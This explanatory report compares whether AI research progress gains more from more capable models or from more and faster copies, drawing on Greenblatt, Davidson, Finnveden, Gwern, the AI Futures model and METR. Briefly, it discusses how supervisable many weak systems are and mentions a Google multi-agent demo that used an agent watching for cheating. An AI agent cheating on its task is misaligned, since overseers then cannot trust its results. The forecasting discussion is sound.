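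### Better methods are not the same as more chips

Greenblatt later clarified that his rates apply to algorithmic progress, not to a tenfold increase in raw compute. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model trained with ten times the compute would be about 3.2 times as large. It would need 3.2 times as much compute per token and, under the square-root rule, generate text at a little over half the speed. Better algorithms don't necessarily have this drawback, and many of them reduce the compute a model needs without making it more capable.

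That is why he expects gains in ability, speed and number of copies at once. He thinks a company that put all its effort into ability might get 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per tenfold gain instead of 1.2. By his figures, it would give up extra copies and speed that together provide nearly four times as much work, and gain only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of ability.

The rates also assume that AI has already automated AI research. Greenblatt thinks the returns at today's level are probably substantially lower, so his 1.2 is not an estimate of how much ability a developer loses by making a current model a tenth of the size.

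### From ability to research speed

Forecasters can't tell how much faster research will go just from how many standard deviations of ability a system gains, so Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* converts ability into an equivalent number of copies. Perhaps no number of average researchers could match a genius, but one can ask how many would match somebody slightly above average.

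In Davidson's illustration, one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, seven standard deviations are worth about 2,200 times as many researchers and make progress 17 times as fast. He concedes that literal copies would stop helping long before that. But most of the "copies" in the calculation stand for better thinking, so he hopes the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

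His parameters imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research about 4 times as fast. He also tried combining a survey of researchers at AI companies with Greenblatt's rates, and got 2.2. (His first attempt gave 1.5, before a reader pointed out that he had used the wrong survey figure.)

Whether better models or more copies would speed up progress more can depend on which estimate of the gain from training compute is right. In Davidson's illustration, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.29 times as fast, while doubling effective training compute makes it 1.52 times as fast by the higher estimate and 1.27 times by the lower one. Davidson thought it seemed wrong that doubling the copies could be the better choice, but this was also a judgement. One critic objected that his calculations were far more elaborate than the evidence for their inputs justified, since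 some of the inputs were guesses by five lab employees.

### Many mediocre AIs before a few brilliant ones

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, started from the hardware instead. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), he argued that anyone who can afford to train a highly capable model can also afford to run a huge number of copies:

1. By the 6ND and 2N rules, the chips that trained a model on D tokens can afterwards process 3D tokens in the time that training took.
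2. The model's size cancels out, so the rate depends on the amount of training text and the length of the run. Compute-optimal training uses more text for a larger model, so if the runs take equally long, the cluster that trained the larger model can process more tokens per second with it.
3. Suppose a developer had used a quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 for a year to train one compute-optimal model. It would have had about 11 trillion parameters, and the chips could then have produced about 23 million tokens per second. That is roughly 500,000 streams of 50 tokens per second.
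4. The world has far fewer AI researchers than 23 million. If one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing much more research than people. When AI first contributes more than people do, the average token must therefore be worth much less than that.

Suppose 100,000 people work as AI researchers. The chips would produce 230 tokens for every second each of them spent thinking, so AI would match their total output when a token was as useful as 1/230 of a second of a researcher's thinking. Finnveden expected such systems to make up for weak individual thoughts by thinking for longer, splitting work into small tasks, or generating many solutions and choosing among them. He also thought they would be easier to supervise than a single brilliant system, because a person could follow each step.

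The fourth step depends on his assumption, stated in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they couldn't, people would dominate AI research until AI understood how to do it, and AI would then overtake them by a huge margin. He also allows for another possibility, in which AI automates one task after another and never matters for tasks where it is worse than people.

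Finnveden has since accepted that he would not have anticipated what people later learned about inference speeds. His 2023 post gave speeds at the time as 30 to 40 tokens per second, and some services now deliver thousands. Reasoning models led to a more basic objection, that extra inference can improve one system's answer and not just produce more answers of the same quality. Finnveden replied that a long chain of ordinary thoughts can still be "lots of mediocre thinking", and that his original list had included thinking for longer. But he conceded that the phrase might be a bad summary when extra inference helps this much. He also thought that o3 might have had enough training on whole chains of reasoning to undermine some of his hopes for easy supervision.

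### Gwern's ten small models and a selector

The essayist Gwern made the boldest claim for small models in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025). He imagined shrinking a model repeatedly, building it into a specialised chip, running ten copies in parallel and using another to pick the best answer. He wrote that this would equal a slower model about ten times "bigger & smarter", but he reported no experiment. His main interest is speed, and he thinks a program that took 1.5 seconds to generate might eventually take 10 milliseconds.

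The claim can hold only with a good selector. Suppose the large model solves 60% of problems in one attempt. If each small model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, ten of them produce at least one right answer 89% of the time, and the selector has to pick a right answer in 67% of those cases to match the large model. If each has a 10% chance, they produce a right answer only 65% of the time, and the selector has to pick it in 92% of those cases, or more if the problems vary in difficulty.

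Gwern acknowledges that redundancy "kills" the gains from choosing among many answers, and suggests training models to vary their attempts. The selector also adds computation. If it is the same size as each of the other ten models and reads everything they write, it does about as much arithmetic as the ten combined, so the whole system does about twice as much as the large model does for one answer. The user still gets an answer sooner, because the ten write at the same time and a model reads much faster than it writes.

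### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Extra speed is more flexible than extra copies. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast can do ten people's jobs in turn, but ten people can't always share a job that one person would do in sequence.

By the square-root rule, chips that run one stream of a large dense model can run about three streams of a model a tenth of the size, each about three times as fast. If both models need the same total number of tokens, the small ones finish sooner by these factors:

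| Share of the work that must happen in order | Small models' advantage in time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 times |
| 10% | 8.2 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times |
| All | 3.2 times |

These factors also limit how inefficient the small models can be and still finish first. If half the work must happen in order and they need five times as many tokens throughout, they finish later than the large model. This calculation also assumes they can do every step. Neither speed nor copies will help if the task depends on an insight the small models have no chance of having.

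Finnveden's argument is therefore strongest for work that splits easily and has testable results, such as searching for bugs in a large program. It is weaker for devising a new theory, where each idea depends on the last and a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

### The case for a few strong models

AI research may benefit more from better thinking than from extra coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Its forecasters expect that if AI rapidly improves itself without extra compute, better taste will be the main cause. Extra coding helps less and less because a company has limited chips for running experiments.

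Choosing among many attempts also takes a lot of compute here, because checking a research idea usually means running an experiment. A thousand mediocre researchers can propose a thousand experiments, but if the company has enough chips to run only ten, the choice of those ten matters most.

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and ten times as many parallel coders are worth only about 3.2 times as much. With those values, Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations would make each experiment about 1.7 times as valuable, and his threefold increase in copies would also multiply effective coding labour by about 1.7. The better taste would help more, because choosing better experiments makes better use of scarce chips, while the chip shortage limits what extra coding can add. The forecasters say that only some of their parameter values are based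 on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

Greenblatt likewise thinks the best researchers at an AI company achieve far more than the median ones, so he doesn't expect the returns to ability to vanish as soon as AI passes the human range. But he thinks those returns could fall steeply soon afterwards, and faster in some fields than in others.

### The case for many fast ones

Greenblatt still expects companies to run large numbers of weaker models, because some work gains more from parallel effort than from intelligence. A company in a hurry would also favour smaller models because they take less time to train, so it could fit several generations into a year. It could also use a slow, capable model for the difficult steps and a fast, weaker one for the rest. He thinks this mixture may come close to a system that is both fast and capable.

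Speed matters most when an opponent is also acting. Gwern gives the example of a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors because a high-speed camera lets it see the other player's move in time to beat it. Being smarter won't help the human player if the robot can always move second. In financial trading, a tiny lead in time can also decide who profits. In other cases, Gwern acknowledges, a slightly smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

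### Replacing guesses with measurements

Large demonstrations in 2026 have not settled how much extra speed or how many extra copies would make up for lower quality. Google reported that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but the newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. The system also had specialised roles, agents that delegated work to other agents, and an agent that watched for cheating. Outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from a better model, how much from the effort put into prompting it, and how much from the use of many agents.

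METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has proposed a more useful experiment, which would plot performance against total cost, including tokens, experiments and human labour, for both people and AI agents. The curves cross at the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. METR illustrated the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

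So far METR has reported only preliminary runs with agents. But the same method could compare a large model with a small one and show at what budget, if any, the larger one becomes the better choice. The speedrun would be fairly favorable to the small model because a computer can measure the training time each attempt achieves, though each measurement requires a training run.
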